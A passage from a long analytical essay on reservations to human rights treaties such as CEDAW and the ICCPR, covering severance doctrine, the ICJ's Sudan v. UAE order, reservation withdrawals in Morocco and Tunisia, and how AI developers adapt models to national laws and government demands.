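*Severing Reservations* (McCall-Smith, 2014), which draws mainly on the core UN human rights treaties, describes a slow but steady growth in the number of states that sever reservations in their own objections. Sweden is the clearest example. Since 2001 it has treated incompatible reservations by several states as severed, including those to CEDAW by Bahrain, Syria and the United Arab Emirates and those to the ICCPR by Botswana, the Maldives and Pakistan.

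McCall-Smith asks whether governments use the language of severance to state a legal view or to improve their own reputations. An objection that requires nothing of Sweden and changes nothing in Bahrain could serve either purpose. Only a minority of states make such objections, so a model can report the practice as a trend but not as a rule that all states accept.

Linderfalk tries to supply the justification he thinks courts and treaty bodies have failed to give, and he rejects several familiar ones. Weighing a state's wish to join against its wish to keep the reservation does not explain why the wish to join should take priority. Discovering years later that a state was never a party would cause practical trouble under any treaty, and many treaties outside human rights also create non-reciprocal duties.

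Linderfalk bases his own argument on good faith, which he understands as the assumption that states act rationally towards a treaty's purposes. He argues that human rights treaties aim at a public order that requires their members to share an understanding of rights. Excluding a state because of an invalid reservation would defeat that aim, so decision-makers should sever the reservation and keep the state in the treaty. One objection is that the same aim should rule out all reservations. Linderfalk replies that a total ban might keep more states from joining.

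This is a good reason to prefer severance once a reservation is known to be invalid, but a state that stays on the list of parties while rejecting the duty that severance would impose does not share the common understanding that Linderfalk values. The theory also does not show that the state agreed to the duty, and this lack of agreement was the American complaint. The theory fits the Commission's rebuttable presumption better than it fits a rule that severs a reservation whatever the state says.

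Augustauskaitė-Keršienė reaches a similar result, but she would write the power to assess reservations into the treaties themselves and give it to the treaty bodies. Severance would be the default, except where the reservation was critical to the state's consent. Her thesis is not entirely consistent, because she then says the most defensible remedy is to leave the state bound by everything except the provision it reserved. This would give an invalid reservation almost exactly the effect the state wanted.

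### Sudan v. United Arab Emirates

In 2025 the ICJ gave full effect to a reservation to the Genocide Convention. Sudan had accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, and of complicity in genocide against the Masalit people of West Darfur. Sudan's only basis for bringing the case was Article IX of the convention, which lets one party take another to the Court. The UAE had made a reservation to that article when it joined in 2005, and neither Sudan nor any other state had objected.

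In the ICJ's *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), Sudan argued that the UAE might not have meant to exclude cases about a state's responsibility for genocide, because its reservation repeated most of Article IX but left out the phrase on that responsibility. Sudan also argued that, even if the UAE did mean to exclude them, the reservation could be incompatible with the convention's purpose, because the Court plays a pivotal part in enforcing the convention.

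The Court found the reservation's wording clear. Disputes about the convention's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" already include disputes about a state's responsibility, so leaving out the phrase about responsibility did not change the reservation's meaning. On validity, the Court reasoned that the reservation excluded one method of settling disputes and left the UAE's substantive duties regarding genocide unchanged. It also noted that it had given effect to reservations to Article IX before. It did not rely on the absence of objections.

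The ICJ refused Sudan's request for emergency measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from its list by nine to seven, according to its press release *The Court rejects Sudan's Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025). Removing the case ended it before full written argument on whether the Court had jurisdiction.

Seven judges dissented in that close vote, but not necessarily because they thought the reservation invalid. Six of them wrote in *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (Bhandari, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) that Sudan should have had a chance to argue the point fully, though they differed on how strong its arguments were. One of the six, Judge Gómez Robledo, agreed in a separate dissent published with the order (ICJ, 2025) that Article IX did not provide even a preliminary basis for jurisdiction. The seventh judge, Yusuf, also dissented on procedural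 grounds, according to *The End of Treaty Reservations as We Know Them* (Opinio Juris, 2025).

Bhandari and colleagues had a strong procedural argument. The Court had removed only two earlier cases in this way, both in 1999, and the applicant had not made an argument about the reservation in either. In the Congo's case against Rwanda, the Court refused emergency measures in 2002 but heard full argument before upholding Rwanda's reservation to Article IX in 2006. Five judges who agreed with that result wrote separately that the validity of such reservations was not self-evident and that the Court should revisit it.

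Critics have also found the 2025 reasoning thin. International Law Blog's *Too Soon to Say* (2026) criticizes the Court for not explaining why the reservation was compatible with the convention in light of the facts Sudan alleged. The University of Birmingham's *State of the pleadings* says more broadly that the Court has never had occasion to directly address the Vienna Convention's whole scheme on reservations. The Court did give a reason, that the ban on genocide still bound the UAE, but it did not really answer Sudan's claim that a duty is worth much less if nobody can enforce it in court.

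The order supports the validity of reservations such as China's exclusion of CEDAW's dispute clause, which CEDAW expressly permits anyway. It gives much less support to Kuwait's reservation, which removes a right rather than a way of enforcing one. A model that cited the case as proof that "the World Court upholds reservations to human rights treaties" would mislead a user who asked about nationality.

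Telling a user that the Court cleared the UAE of complicity in genocide would be a worse mistake. The Court took no position on Sudan's accusations. It said that the UAE must comply with the convention whether or not it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, and remains responsible for any breach.

### What a model can say, and what would settle the matter

When the authorities disagree, a model can still state clearly who has decided what. Suppose a user in Dubai asks whether CEDAW gives her the same right as her husband to pass on nationality. The model can tell her that the treaty does, that the UAE has a reservation to that article, and that Sweden considers the UAE bound by the treaty without the benefit of any reservations incompatible with it. It should add that Sweden's view does not bind the UAE and that it knows of no binding court ruling on the question. If the CEDAW committee has commented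 on the reservation, the model should report that too and explain that the committee's view carries weight but is not a judgment.

Augustauskaitė-Keršienė wants AI tools built on official treaty records to identify patterns and signal possible conflicts without assigning legal validity, and to carry a notice that human experts make the final interpretation. That is sensible for a public database, which readers might mistake for a UN ruling, but too cautious for a user who asks how strong her argument is. A lawyer would give her an estimate, and a model can do the same if it labels the estimate as its own and gives its reasons. It could say, for example, that a general reservation like Oman's is probably invalid, that a permitted exclusion of the dispute clause is valid, and that a precise exclusion of equal nationality rights is open to serious challenge.

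An agent that has to act cannot leave the question of validity open. If a Kuwaiti registry's agent must obey CEDAW, it needs an answer on whether Article 9 forbids a rejection before issuing it. The registry or its supplier should specify in advance whose finding on validity counts, and send cases to a human official where no such finding exists. Otherwise the agent would be deciding a disputed point of international law each time it processed a form.

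The simplest way to settle such a dispute is for the state to withdraw its reservation. A binding judgment would settle it between the parties to the case, but states can block this by opting out of the treaty's dispute clause, as the UAE has done under CEDAW. Governments could also adopt a protocol giving the CEDAW committee power to rule on reservations, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those with the broadest reservations would probably stay out.

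The General Assembly could still ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on reservations, as it did in 1950. This time it would ask whether CEDAW permits reservations to equal nationality rights, and what obligations a reserving state has if it does not. A reserving state could not block the request by refusing the court's jurisdiction. The opinion would not be binding, but neither was the court's 1951 opinion, which governments used as the basis for the Vienna Convention's rules on reservations.

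## Whether a government's reservation speaks for its people

Even a valid reservation only limits what a state owes under a treaty; it doesn't show that the state's people agree with it. This matters to a developer choosing whether a model should defer to states or users. If most Kuwaitis support their government's reservation on children's nationality, giving it weight also respects the views of most Kuwaiti users. But if the reservation mainly protects a law that officials wanted to keep, giving it weight favors the government over some of the people it governs.

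### Why governments make reservations

Governments usually explain their reservations by pointing to existing laws. In its original reservation on children's nationality, reproduced in *Reservations and Declarations*, Tunisia said that CEDAW's rule "must not conflict" with a chapter of the Tunisian nationality code. The United Nations' *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW* records a similar statement by Chile, which was under military rule when it signed in 1980. Chile declared that some provisions were "not entirely compatible with current Chilean legislation" and added that a commission was studying reform of the civil code.

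*Reservations to the Convention on the Elimination*, a report from about 2004, attributes most reservations in the Middle East and North Africa to sharia or similar grounds. But the reason governments give may not be the whole cause. A government that cites sharia is usually also protecting a family code that its own officials or legislators wrote, and a neighbouring Muslim-majority state may have a quite different code.

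In *Qualified Ratification*, Neumayer (2005) compared countries' reservations to six core human rights treaties to test two explanations for them. Liberal democracies should have more reservations if these are a legitimate way for countries that take rights seriously to fit treaties to their circumstances, and fewer if they are a way to avoid obligations. Neumayer found that liberal democracies had more reservations, understandings and declarations than other countries.

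That result weakens the common assumption that reservations come mainly from dictatorships. But a count of statements doesn't measure how much they exclude. The United States attached 14 statements to the ICCPR, while Oman's single general reservation to CEDAW may exclude more rights than all 14.

Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, offers a different explanation for why democracies make reservations. He measured how well each country's domestic law protected civil and political rights and personal safety from the state, and compared this with what the treaty required. Governments were more likely to make reservations when their own standards were laxer than the treaty's and their courts were likely to enforce it. A government whose judges never rule against it can join without reservations, keep its laws and risk very little at home. So the absence of a reservation does not show that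 a country's laws or its people's opinions agree with the whole treaty.

In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) compared reservations to individual paragraphs rather than whole treaties. Across ten treaties, they found that states reserved more often against demanding provisions, meaning those that create a strong, precise duty requiring domestic action. CEDAW's paragraph on children's nationality fits that description well. They concluded that regime type and legal system do not fully explain reservations, because governments also weigh how burdensome each duty would be. An expanded version of their data contains only 1,013 reservations among about 78,000 pairings of a state with a provision, or 1.3 percent. This method reveals little about general reservations like Oman's, which name no provision.

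CEDAW fits Neumayer's pattern poorly. In data covering 1981 to 2019, more democratic countries were less likely to attach reservations to it. States with worse records on women's rights tended to exclude its core articles, while those with better records more often excluded procedural or secondary ones. States that joined with reservations were less likely to see women's rights improve afterwards. The reservations may have contributed to that, but political resistance to women's rights could explain both.

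None of these studies set out to measure whether citizens agreed with a reservation. They suggest that governments respond largely to the legal burden a provision would impose, which is a reason not to treat a reservation as a statement of public opinion. But a law that is hard to change may still be popular, so the research does not show how much public support a particular reservation has.

### Morocco's withdrawal

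Morocco joined CEDAW in 1993 with reservations to its provisions on equality in marriage and children's nationality, among others. In March 2006 it announced that it intended to withdraw several of them. In June, women's groups from the region launched a campaign in Rabat called Equality without Reservation. At Morocco's 2008 review, its delegation told the CEDAW Committee that the government "had withdrawn" some reservations and replaced most of the one on marriage with an interpretative declaration. The CEDAW Committee (2008) expressed concern that the UN had received no formal notice of these changes.

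On 10 December 2008 King Mohammed VI called Morocco's reservations obsolete and promised to remove them all, but Morocco sent the UN no notice of withdrawal for more than two years. WLUML's *Morocco* reports that the Association démocratique des femmes du Maroc, a women's group in the campaign, criticized the state's "ambiguous position". Human Rights Watch (2010) complained about the delay in an open letter to the king. On 8 April 2011 Morocco notified the UN that it was withdrawing its reservations on children's nationality and on the whole marriage article, which was more than its delegation had described in 2008. By then protests had spread across the region and the king had promised a new constitution.

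Much of the change in Moroccan law came before the withdrawal. The 2004 family code gave husbands and wives equal rights and responsibilities and improved women's access to divorce. A later reform let Moroccan women married to foreigners pass their nationality to their children, but Human Rights Watch noted in its letter that the reform did not apply if the husband was not Muslim. A husband could still repudiate his wife without giving a reason, while a wife who wanted the same had to compensate him. Judges could also let people marry before 18, which mostly affected girls.

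The withdrawal repealed none of these rules, but Morocco could no longer cite a reservation when the committee asked about them. Morocco also kept two declarations, according to EFI, a feminist network in the Mediterranean region. One makes CEDAW's general duty to end discrimination subject to sharia and the rules of royal succession. The other limits women's freedom to choose a home by reference to two articles of the old personal status code, which the 2004 family code replaced. A model that tells a Moroccan user "your country lifted its reservations" would be right about nationality and marriage but leave out both declarations.

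### Tunisia's withdrawal

When Tunisia ratified CEDAW with reservations in 1985, it already had one of the region's most liberal family laws, dating from 1956. Before the revolution of January 2011, the government had promised to withdraw the reservations, and the CEDAW Committee had welcomed the commitment. After President Ben Ali fell, the interim cabinet adopted a draft decree on 16 August 2011 to lift every specific reservation. Human Rights Watch (2011) called Tunisia the first country in the region to do this. But the UN confirmed receipt of the formal notice only on 23 April 2014, according to Human Rights Watch (2014). The UN's notice to other governments, *Convention sur l'élimination de toutes les formes de discrimination* (2014), also lists Tunisia's declaration on women's freedom to choose a home as withdrawn.

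Tunisia kept its general declaration, under which it will not take any "organizational or legislative decision" required by CEDAW that would conflict with the first chapter of its constitution. *Tunisia Withdraws Declaration and Reservations to Convention* (Tuttle, 2014) quotes this declaration, but a model that read only the title could conclude that nothing was left. Tunisia has also replaced its constitution twice since 1985, in 2014 and 2022, so the same wording now refers to a different text.

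After the withdrawal, iKNOW Politics' *Tunisia's 2014 Parliamentary Elections* noted that Tunisian law still discriminated against women in inheritance and child custody. In 2018 President Essebsi proposed making equal inheritance the default, but parliament never passed the bill.

UNICEF's *Reservations to CEDAW* attributes withdrawals to a combination of patient civil society work, domestic political change and outside events. The histories of Morocco and Tunisia fit that account. International pressure also seems to help. Across nine human rights treaties up to 2014, a state was about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw a reservation in a year when a treaty body was reviewing it, and each additional objection from another state was associated with an increase of roughly one point. In Morocco and Tunisia, though, the governments responded to review with promises and gave formal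 notice of withdrawal years later.

The reservations had not expressed the popular will, and the withdrawals may not have either. In Morocco, the king made the decisive promise. In Tunisia, an unelected cabinet made the decision two months before voters chose a new assembly. The campaigners represented many women who wanted change, but their campaign does not show what the population as a whole wanted.

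### What people say in surveys

In late 2011, months after both decisions, Pew Research Center surveyed Muslims in the two countries, where nearly everyone is Muslim. Only about 15 percent in each country said that sons and daughters should inherit equally (*The World's Muslims*, 2013). Tunisia's reservation to CEDAW's marriage article had expressly protected the country's inheritance rules, so on this point the reservation was closer to public opinion than the withdrawal was.

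Opinion on divorce was very different. About 81 percent in Tunisia and 73 percent in Morocco said that a wife should have the right to divorce her husband. Both governments had made reservations to the paragraph on equal rights in marriage and divorce, so each government's reservations covered one rule that most people supported and touched another on which most favoured women's rights. In Egypt only 22 percent said a wife should have that right, so Egypt's reservation, which defends the requirement that a wife obtain a judge's ruling, probably had considerable support.

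These answers need careful reading, because more than nine in ten respondents in Tunisia and Morocco also said that a wife must always obey her husband, which is hard to reconcile with strong support for her right to leave him. Opinion can easily look liberal or conservative depending on which question a poll's sponsor reports. The figures are also 15 years old, so a model that uses them should give their date.

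Americans also seem to support some of their government's reservations more than others. In a 2015 Pew survey, 67 percent said people should be able to make public statements offensive to minority groups, and 28 percent said the government should be able to prevent them. That broadly supports the US reservation to Article 20 of the ICCPR, although the question was about offence and the article is about incitement. The reservation on executing people for crimes committed as minors looks much less popular. In a 2002 Gallup poll, 26 percent of Americans favoured the death penalty for juveniles. The poll doesn't show what the public thought when the US ratified the treaty in 1992, but the reservation was still in force in 2002.

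Even when a strong majority supports a government's position, a particular user may disagree. In Tunisia, 15 percent favoured equal inheritance, and people unhappy with inheritance law may be more likely to ask a chatbot about it.

### Who had a vote

The US Senate is the strongest example of an elected body approving a reservation. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, and in 1992 the Senate consented to the ICCPR subject to the conditions the executive had proposed. Voters could remove the senators who agreed. A foreign developer that overrides those conditions has a much weaker claim to speak for Americans than the Senate does.

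The Senate's approval is still limited evidence of public support. Senators voted on a package, so their votes don't show support for each condition, and probably few voters followed the details. The death penalty reservation also concerned people who were too young to vote when they committed their crimes.

When Kuwait joined CEDAW in 1994, Kuwaiti women could not vote in parliamentary elections, and one of the country's original reservations protected that rule. Kuwait withdrew that reservation in 2005, after parliament gave women the vote, but kept the one on children's nationality. The women whose rights the nationality reservation limited therefore had no vote when their government made it.

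A defender of the reservation can point out that women voted in several elections after 2005, and the parliaments they helped to elect did not give mothers equal nationality rights. This is some evidence of acceptance, though voters choose candidates for many reasons and the emir suspended parliament in 2024. Those elections also left out the people with most at stake, because a child denied Kuwaiti nationality does not become a Kuwaiti voter as an adult. The rule therefore removes from the electorate many of those who would vote to change it.

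The best reply in defense of Kuwait's reservation is that the same government accepted the rest of CEDAW, also without a mandate from women. If the fact that women could not vote discredits the reservation, it seems to discredit Kuwait's promises under the treaty as well. International law avoids this problem because a government's consent is valid under it whether or not its people elected that government.

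This argument works well against the claim that a state's undemocratic reservation has no legal effect, but less well as a reason for a model to treat the reservation as the will of the people. Joining CEDAW gave Kuwaiti women protections, while the reservation withheld one. A government without a mandate has a stronger claim to bind itself than to decide that others will go without a right.

People without a vote can still press for change. Yahyaoui Krivenko argues that including domestic groups in negotiations over reservations makes international law more legitimate. A model that described "Morocco's position" in 2009 by quoting only the official text would leave out the women's groups that were pressing for withdrawal.

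### What would show popular support

The best evidence that a reservation speaks for a country's people would be a separate vote on it, after public debate, by a legislature chosen in free elections in which the affected adults could vote. The evidence would be stronger if later governments of other parties had kept the reservation. The US reservation on Article 20 meets most of this standard. Administrations of both parties have kept it, but the Senate never voted on it separately.

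Where no such vote exists, surveys can help if the questions are about the rule itself. In Kuwait, researchers could ask whether a Kuwaiti mother married to a foreigner should be able to pass on her nationality on the same terms as a Kuwaiti father. They would need to report women's and men's answers separately and to interview the children of such marriages, many of whom would be excluded from a sample of citizens. Respondents would also have to be able to criticize the law without fear. If large majorities of both women and men favoured the current rule, that would be real evidence that the reservation reflects the views of most Kuwaitis.

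With such a result, a model could tell a user that most people surveyed support the rule, and could help an official make that point to the CEDAW committee. The result would not show that the rule is fair to the children it excludes. Without such survey evidence, a model should write "the Kuwaiti government maintains a reservation" rather than "Kuwaitis believe".

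## How AI companies adapt models to national law

A company that offers a model in Kuwait needs to know which Kuwaiti laws it must obey and what to do if one of them limits its model's answers. It does not need a view on whether Kuwaitis support their government's reservation to CEDAW. Search engines and social networks have faced similar legal limits for more than twenty years, and AI companies have borrowed some of their methods.

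### What search and social media companies did

Platforms usually respond to a national ban by geo-blocking, which means hiding an item from users who appear to be in that country and leaving it up everywhere else. In 2012, Twitter built a tool for this that showed a notice in place of the post to users in the country that had demanded its removal. Facebook used the same method on the Thai group that criticized the king.

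The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, formed in 2008. Its *Implementation Guidelines* contain detailed rules for how member companies should handle government demands. A company should ask the government to follow its own legal procedures and to put the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official. The company should then interpret both the demand and the government's jurisdiction narrowly. If the demand seems overbroad or unlawful, the company can ask for changes or go to court, although GNI does not expect it to fight every case.

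Users should also get a clear notice that gives the reason for the block and names the authority that demanded it. The digital rights group CDT (2022) points out that such notices let users challenge a demand and let the public see how governments get content taken down.

Companies also publish counts of the government demands they receive. Google released the first of these transparency reports in 2010, partly because of its commitment to GNI (Ross 2026, *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions*). According to Ross, officials often flag posts as breaches of the platform's own rules, and most reports don't count the resulting removals as responses to a government.

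GNI asks its members to compare each country's law with international standards, especially the ICCPR's articles on privacy (Article 17) and expression (Article 19). It makes no exception for provisions that a state has excluded by reservation. Where human rights instruments differ, the individual should get "the most protective provisions of applicable law". This is close to the full-text rule, though a government could reply that a clause it reserved against is not applicable law. GNI's guidelines are also much narrower than CEDAW. They cover whether Kuwaitis can read and write about the nationality act, but not whether a registry may apply it.

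Where local law conflicts with international rights, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) takes the same approach as Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles. *The Operation of the GNI Principles* acknowledges that a company that follows GNI's principles may have its service blocked or may decide to leave the country. GNI does not tell members when to leave, because leaving has drawbacks too. For example, if a developer withdrew its model from Kuwait over a speech law, a Kuwaiti mother would lose the model's help with her petition.

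### Why a model is harder to restrict

A court can order a platform to hide a post at a specific web address. The platform can confirm that it has complied, and can restore the post if it wins an appeal. An AI model, however, generates a new answer each time, so there is no stored answer to block.

If Kuwait made it a crime to insult the nationality act, a platform could wait for orders about particular posts, but an AI developer would have to decide in advance which of a model's countless possible answers count as insults, and would probably restrict far more than a court would. Models also give different answers to the same question, and users can sometimes get around a restriction by rewording a request, as Albergotti (2026) notes in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*.

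Omissions are also harder to notice than blocked posts, because a person whose post is blocked knows what is missing. If a model leaves CEDAW out of an answer about Kuwaiti nationality, the answer still reads fluently, and there is no fuller version to compare it with.

The older methods still work for the parts of an AI product that consist of separate items. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company can block individual search results, restrict sharing of specific content, and hide GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users publish.

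Geo-blocking can also work for a narrow type of output that software can recognize. In January 2026, after users had made sexualized images of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok, X announced that it would block Grok from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear in countries where this is illegal. A filter can recognize a bikini fairly reliably, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing an unlawful insult to a statute from a lawyer's criticism of it.

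### Four ways to localize a model

The easiest way to adapt a model is to change its system prompt. A deployer could add one line for users in Kuwait, such as "Kuwait has a reservation to Article 9, paragraph 2 of CEDAW", and could change it within minutes if Kuwait withdrew the reservation. The instruction affects only the conversations that include it, so the deployer can limit it to one country about as accurately as the deployer can locate users. But a system prompt has limited room for instructions, and the model may not follow them consistently.

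Retrieval gives the model documents to consult before it answers. For reservations, these would include the UN's status record, the objections and the nationality act. This is the best way to keep legal facts current, since a developer can't retrain a model each time a state joins a treaty. The developer should choose documents according to the country the question is about, because a lawyer in Copenhagen who asks about Kuwait needs the same law as a user in Kuwait City. The choice can also slant the answer, since a model that retrieved only ministry publications would give the ministry's account, even if every quotation were accurate.

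Post-training changes the model itself. It can improve the model's use of a dialect, teach it to refuse certain requests, or make it express a political viewpoint by default. Albergotti reports that OpenAI uses post-training for local versions because retraining the whole model would cost too much. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers already enforce their own rules through such training and by removing unwanted material from the training data.

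To confine post-training to one country, a company has to run a separate version of the model there. Even then, the effects may spread to other subjects. A model trained to avoid criticizing one royal family may become evasive about monarchies in general, including when users ask about the British reservation on succession to the throne. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the company had trained the model to give a particular answer or the answer was a mistake.

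An output filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's draft and stops anything prohibited. A company can switch it on by country, and because the filter records what it stopped, the company can easily tell the user that something was blocked. But filters are crude, and one meant to block criticism of Kuwait's nationality act could also block a translation of the CEDAW committee's comments on it, while missing the same criticism in different words.

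A legal-information chatbot needs only retrieval and a short instruction to handle reservations well. Post-training is useful for Gulf Arabic, but it isn't needed for a model to report that Kuwait excluded a paragraph of CEDAW. If a government wants post-training on reservations, it probably wants to change how the model describes the rule rather than to supply missing information.

### OpenAI's localization policy

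OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on 6 February 2026. The policy's red lines apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to exclude or manipulate people or to weaken participation in civic life.

OpenAI promises more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localization may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

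Under these commitments, ChatGPT could explain Kuwait's nationality rule in Gulf Arabic, but it could not hide that CEDAW gives mothers equal rights. If a Kuwaiti statute banned that information, ChatGPT would have to tell the user that it had left something out. Kuwait's reservation would not justify an omission, because it places no legal requirement on OpenAI.

The exception for tone allows more variation than it appears to. A model might describe the rule as "a traditional feature of family law" in Kuwait and as "discrimination against mothers" in Denmark. Both answers could contain the same facts about CEDAW and the reservation, but the two users would probably form different opinions of the rule.

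The disclosure promise may also conflict with other laws. A state could ban both the information and any notice that it is missing, and OpenAI's February policy has no exception for such a ban. In its separate, weaker policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) only reserves the right to tell users, where the law allows, about demands to restrict content. If it received an order it could not disclose, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its promise or stop offering the affected feature in that country.

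### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's policy gives one example of localization, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. The adaptation OpenAI describes concerns teaching rather than restrictions on speech, although a curriculum can contain contested judgments, especially about history.

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped this version would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not final, so the report is better evidence of what the UAE wanted than of what OpenAI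 agreed to.

The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might see a notice that the request violates local law. The notice would disclose the restriction, but the restriction would still be too broad, because asking about gay rights is not promoting LGBTQ+ content. Under GNI's guidelines, the company should interpret the ban narrowly and answer the question.

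The UAE has considerable leverage over OpenAI as a customer, host and investor, and could influence its products without issuing a legal demand. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the country as the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. The partnership includes a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, has bought shares in OpenAI, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

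The UAE has since expanded its use of OpenAI's models in administration. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. In one project, the emirate is turning its regulations into a form that models can read, so that the models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it.

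Another five-year agreement will bring OpenAI's models to government bodies, businesses and schools through a G42 subsidiary. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the partnership with Abu Dhabi's government began early in the year. It is unclear whether the version that follows a political line has launched.

OpenAI also lets business and education customers in the UAE use its models on chips inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. This changes where the models run but doesn't by itself change their answers.

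The design used to check food imports would also work for nationality applications, the subject of the UAE's reservation to Article 9 of CEDAW. If officials loaded the nationality law into such a system, it would apply the domestic rule behind the reservation without containing the reservation or the treaty. The link from each assessment to a rule would be valuable if the applicant could see it too, because she would then know which provision to challenge.

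### Do OpenAI's limits cover a government's version?

OpenAI's red lines clearly apply to a government's version of its models, but its promises about facts and disclosure probably don't, because they cover only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. A version that a ministry runs for its own staff is not a direct consumer product.

OpenAI's policy describes the Model Spec's rules as applying everywhere its models operate, but those rules let a deployer ask for a particular perspective within the limits OpenAI sets. A ministry could therefore instruct its model to defend the government's position. OpenAI could not localize ChatGPT to do the same without breaking its consumer promises.

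This may be acceptable when the users are officials who know whose tool they are using, but it is much harder to defend for a service that the public uses. In 2025 OpenAI gave customized ChatGPT for citizens as an example of what its programme for governments might provide (Fortune, 2025). If a ministry offered such a service under its own name, OpenAI could argue that the ministry was the provider and that the consumer promises didn't apply. The woman asking about her children's nationality would have no way to know that.

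OpenAI could fix this by making the promises depend on who uses the product rather than who provides it. Any service open to the public would then have to keep the balance of facts and disclose omissions, whichever government provided it.

### National models

Some governments fund their own models instead. The Qatar Computing Research Institute develops Fanar. Humain, a state-backed AI company, now develops ALLaM, which began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority. Both projects aim for better Arabic and closer knowledge of the region's culture and religion.

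Both projects relied partly on foreign models. Fanar's first release included two language models, one trained from scratch and the other built on Google's Gemma. ALLaM's developers built several of their early models on Meta's Llama 2. A government that builds on a foreign model controls the later training, but some of the original developer's choices may remain in the model.

Fanar's first release also sent questions about Islam to a separate retrieval system based on religious sources. This makes sense for a question about prayer, but it could mislead someone who asks why Qatar excluded the CEDAW paragraph on children's nationality, because Qatar's reservation cites its citizenship law. Answering that question requires the treaty record and the statute, and a national model has no advantage on it unless its developers have included both.

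China regulates models much more directly. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) reports that China requires training data to reflect "core socialist values", controls what models may produce and requires a licence before release. Providers must also file security self-assessments with the country's internet regulator.

Chinese developers have to train their models to give acceptable answers to political questions, because a model that refused all political questions would not meet the requirements a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024. Under these requirements, a service must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is not supposed to answer, but it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system.

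China's main rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can remove a filter for users abroad. The effects of post-training are harder to remove. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone who downloads them in any country also gets those effects.

### What other developers publish

Google's AI principles commit it to aligning its systems with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. As a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), Google has also accepted guidelines on interpreting government demands narrowly and notifying users. In its policy brief, GNI applies those guidelines to AI services and asks deployers to explain which laws affect a service and, where the law allows, to notify users when a government restricts it.

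Members also promise not to enter voluntary agreements that limit users' expression in ways inconsistent with GNI's principles. This promise would be relevant if a government asked Google to build a model that follows an official political line, because the contract would be voluntary and Google could not justify it as compliance with local law.

Anthropic addresses local law mainly by limiting what deployers may ask of Claude. Under Claude's constitution, the model should refuse by default to help a deployer act illegally against users, including through illegal discrimination. This protects users from discrimination only where the law prohibits it, so it would not protect a mother from Kuwait's nationality rule, which is lawful in Kuwait. An applicant whose file Claude processes may not count as a user either. In such cases, the only remaining protection is Claude's own ethical values,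 which are less predictable than a rule.

xAI's block on Grok images shows another company using domestic law to decide where a restriction applies. The block is easy to justify because it protects the people in the images. But the same mechanism would also work for a law that protects a government from criticism, so a developer needs some standard other than local illegality to tell the two apart.

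### What is known about government requests

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The total rose to 794 from 309 in the previous six months (224, 75 and 10 respectively), though OpenAI's growth and more officials knowing about its data could explain much of the increase.

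These figures cover only requests for user data, not requests to change a model's behaviour. Governments can also demand that OpenAI remove content, but they must explain the legal basis and identify the content precisely. OpenAI then considers its own rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. This procedure suits a shared conversation or a published GPT, but not a request to make ChatGPT kinder to a government, because such a request identifies no particular item.

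Ross notes that transparency reports do not seem to cover demands to change training data or guardrails (restrictions on what a model will do). These demands matter most here because a single change to post-training could affect every answer about a country's nationality law, and a report that counts removed items would not include it.

In 2026 Meta's Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had sought users' prompts or models' answers, or had asked companies to make models include, omit, promote or avoid particular content or opinions. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, reports the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

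Fifteen of the agencies replied formally, but none provided the information. Most said they had no such information or no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding some of it, and India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets. Asare-Kyei is right that the public knows too little, but the replies don't show that governments are secretly changing models. Some agencies may never have asked for changes. The five countries also have working freedom of information laws, so the results are not evidence about governments such as the UAE's or China's.

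Even good reports of government demands would miss much of governments' influence on AI models. According to the Global Network Initiative, governments can also shape models through purchasing, investment and informal threats. For example, a US executive order of July 2025 used federal purchasing rules to discourage what the Trump administration called "woke AI". The UAE's version of ChatGPT would also be a purchase, so a count of legal demands would not include it.

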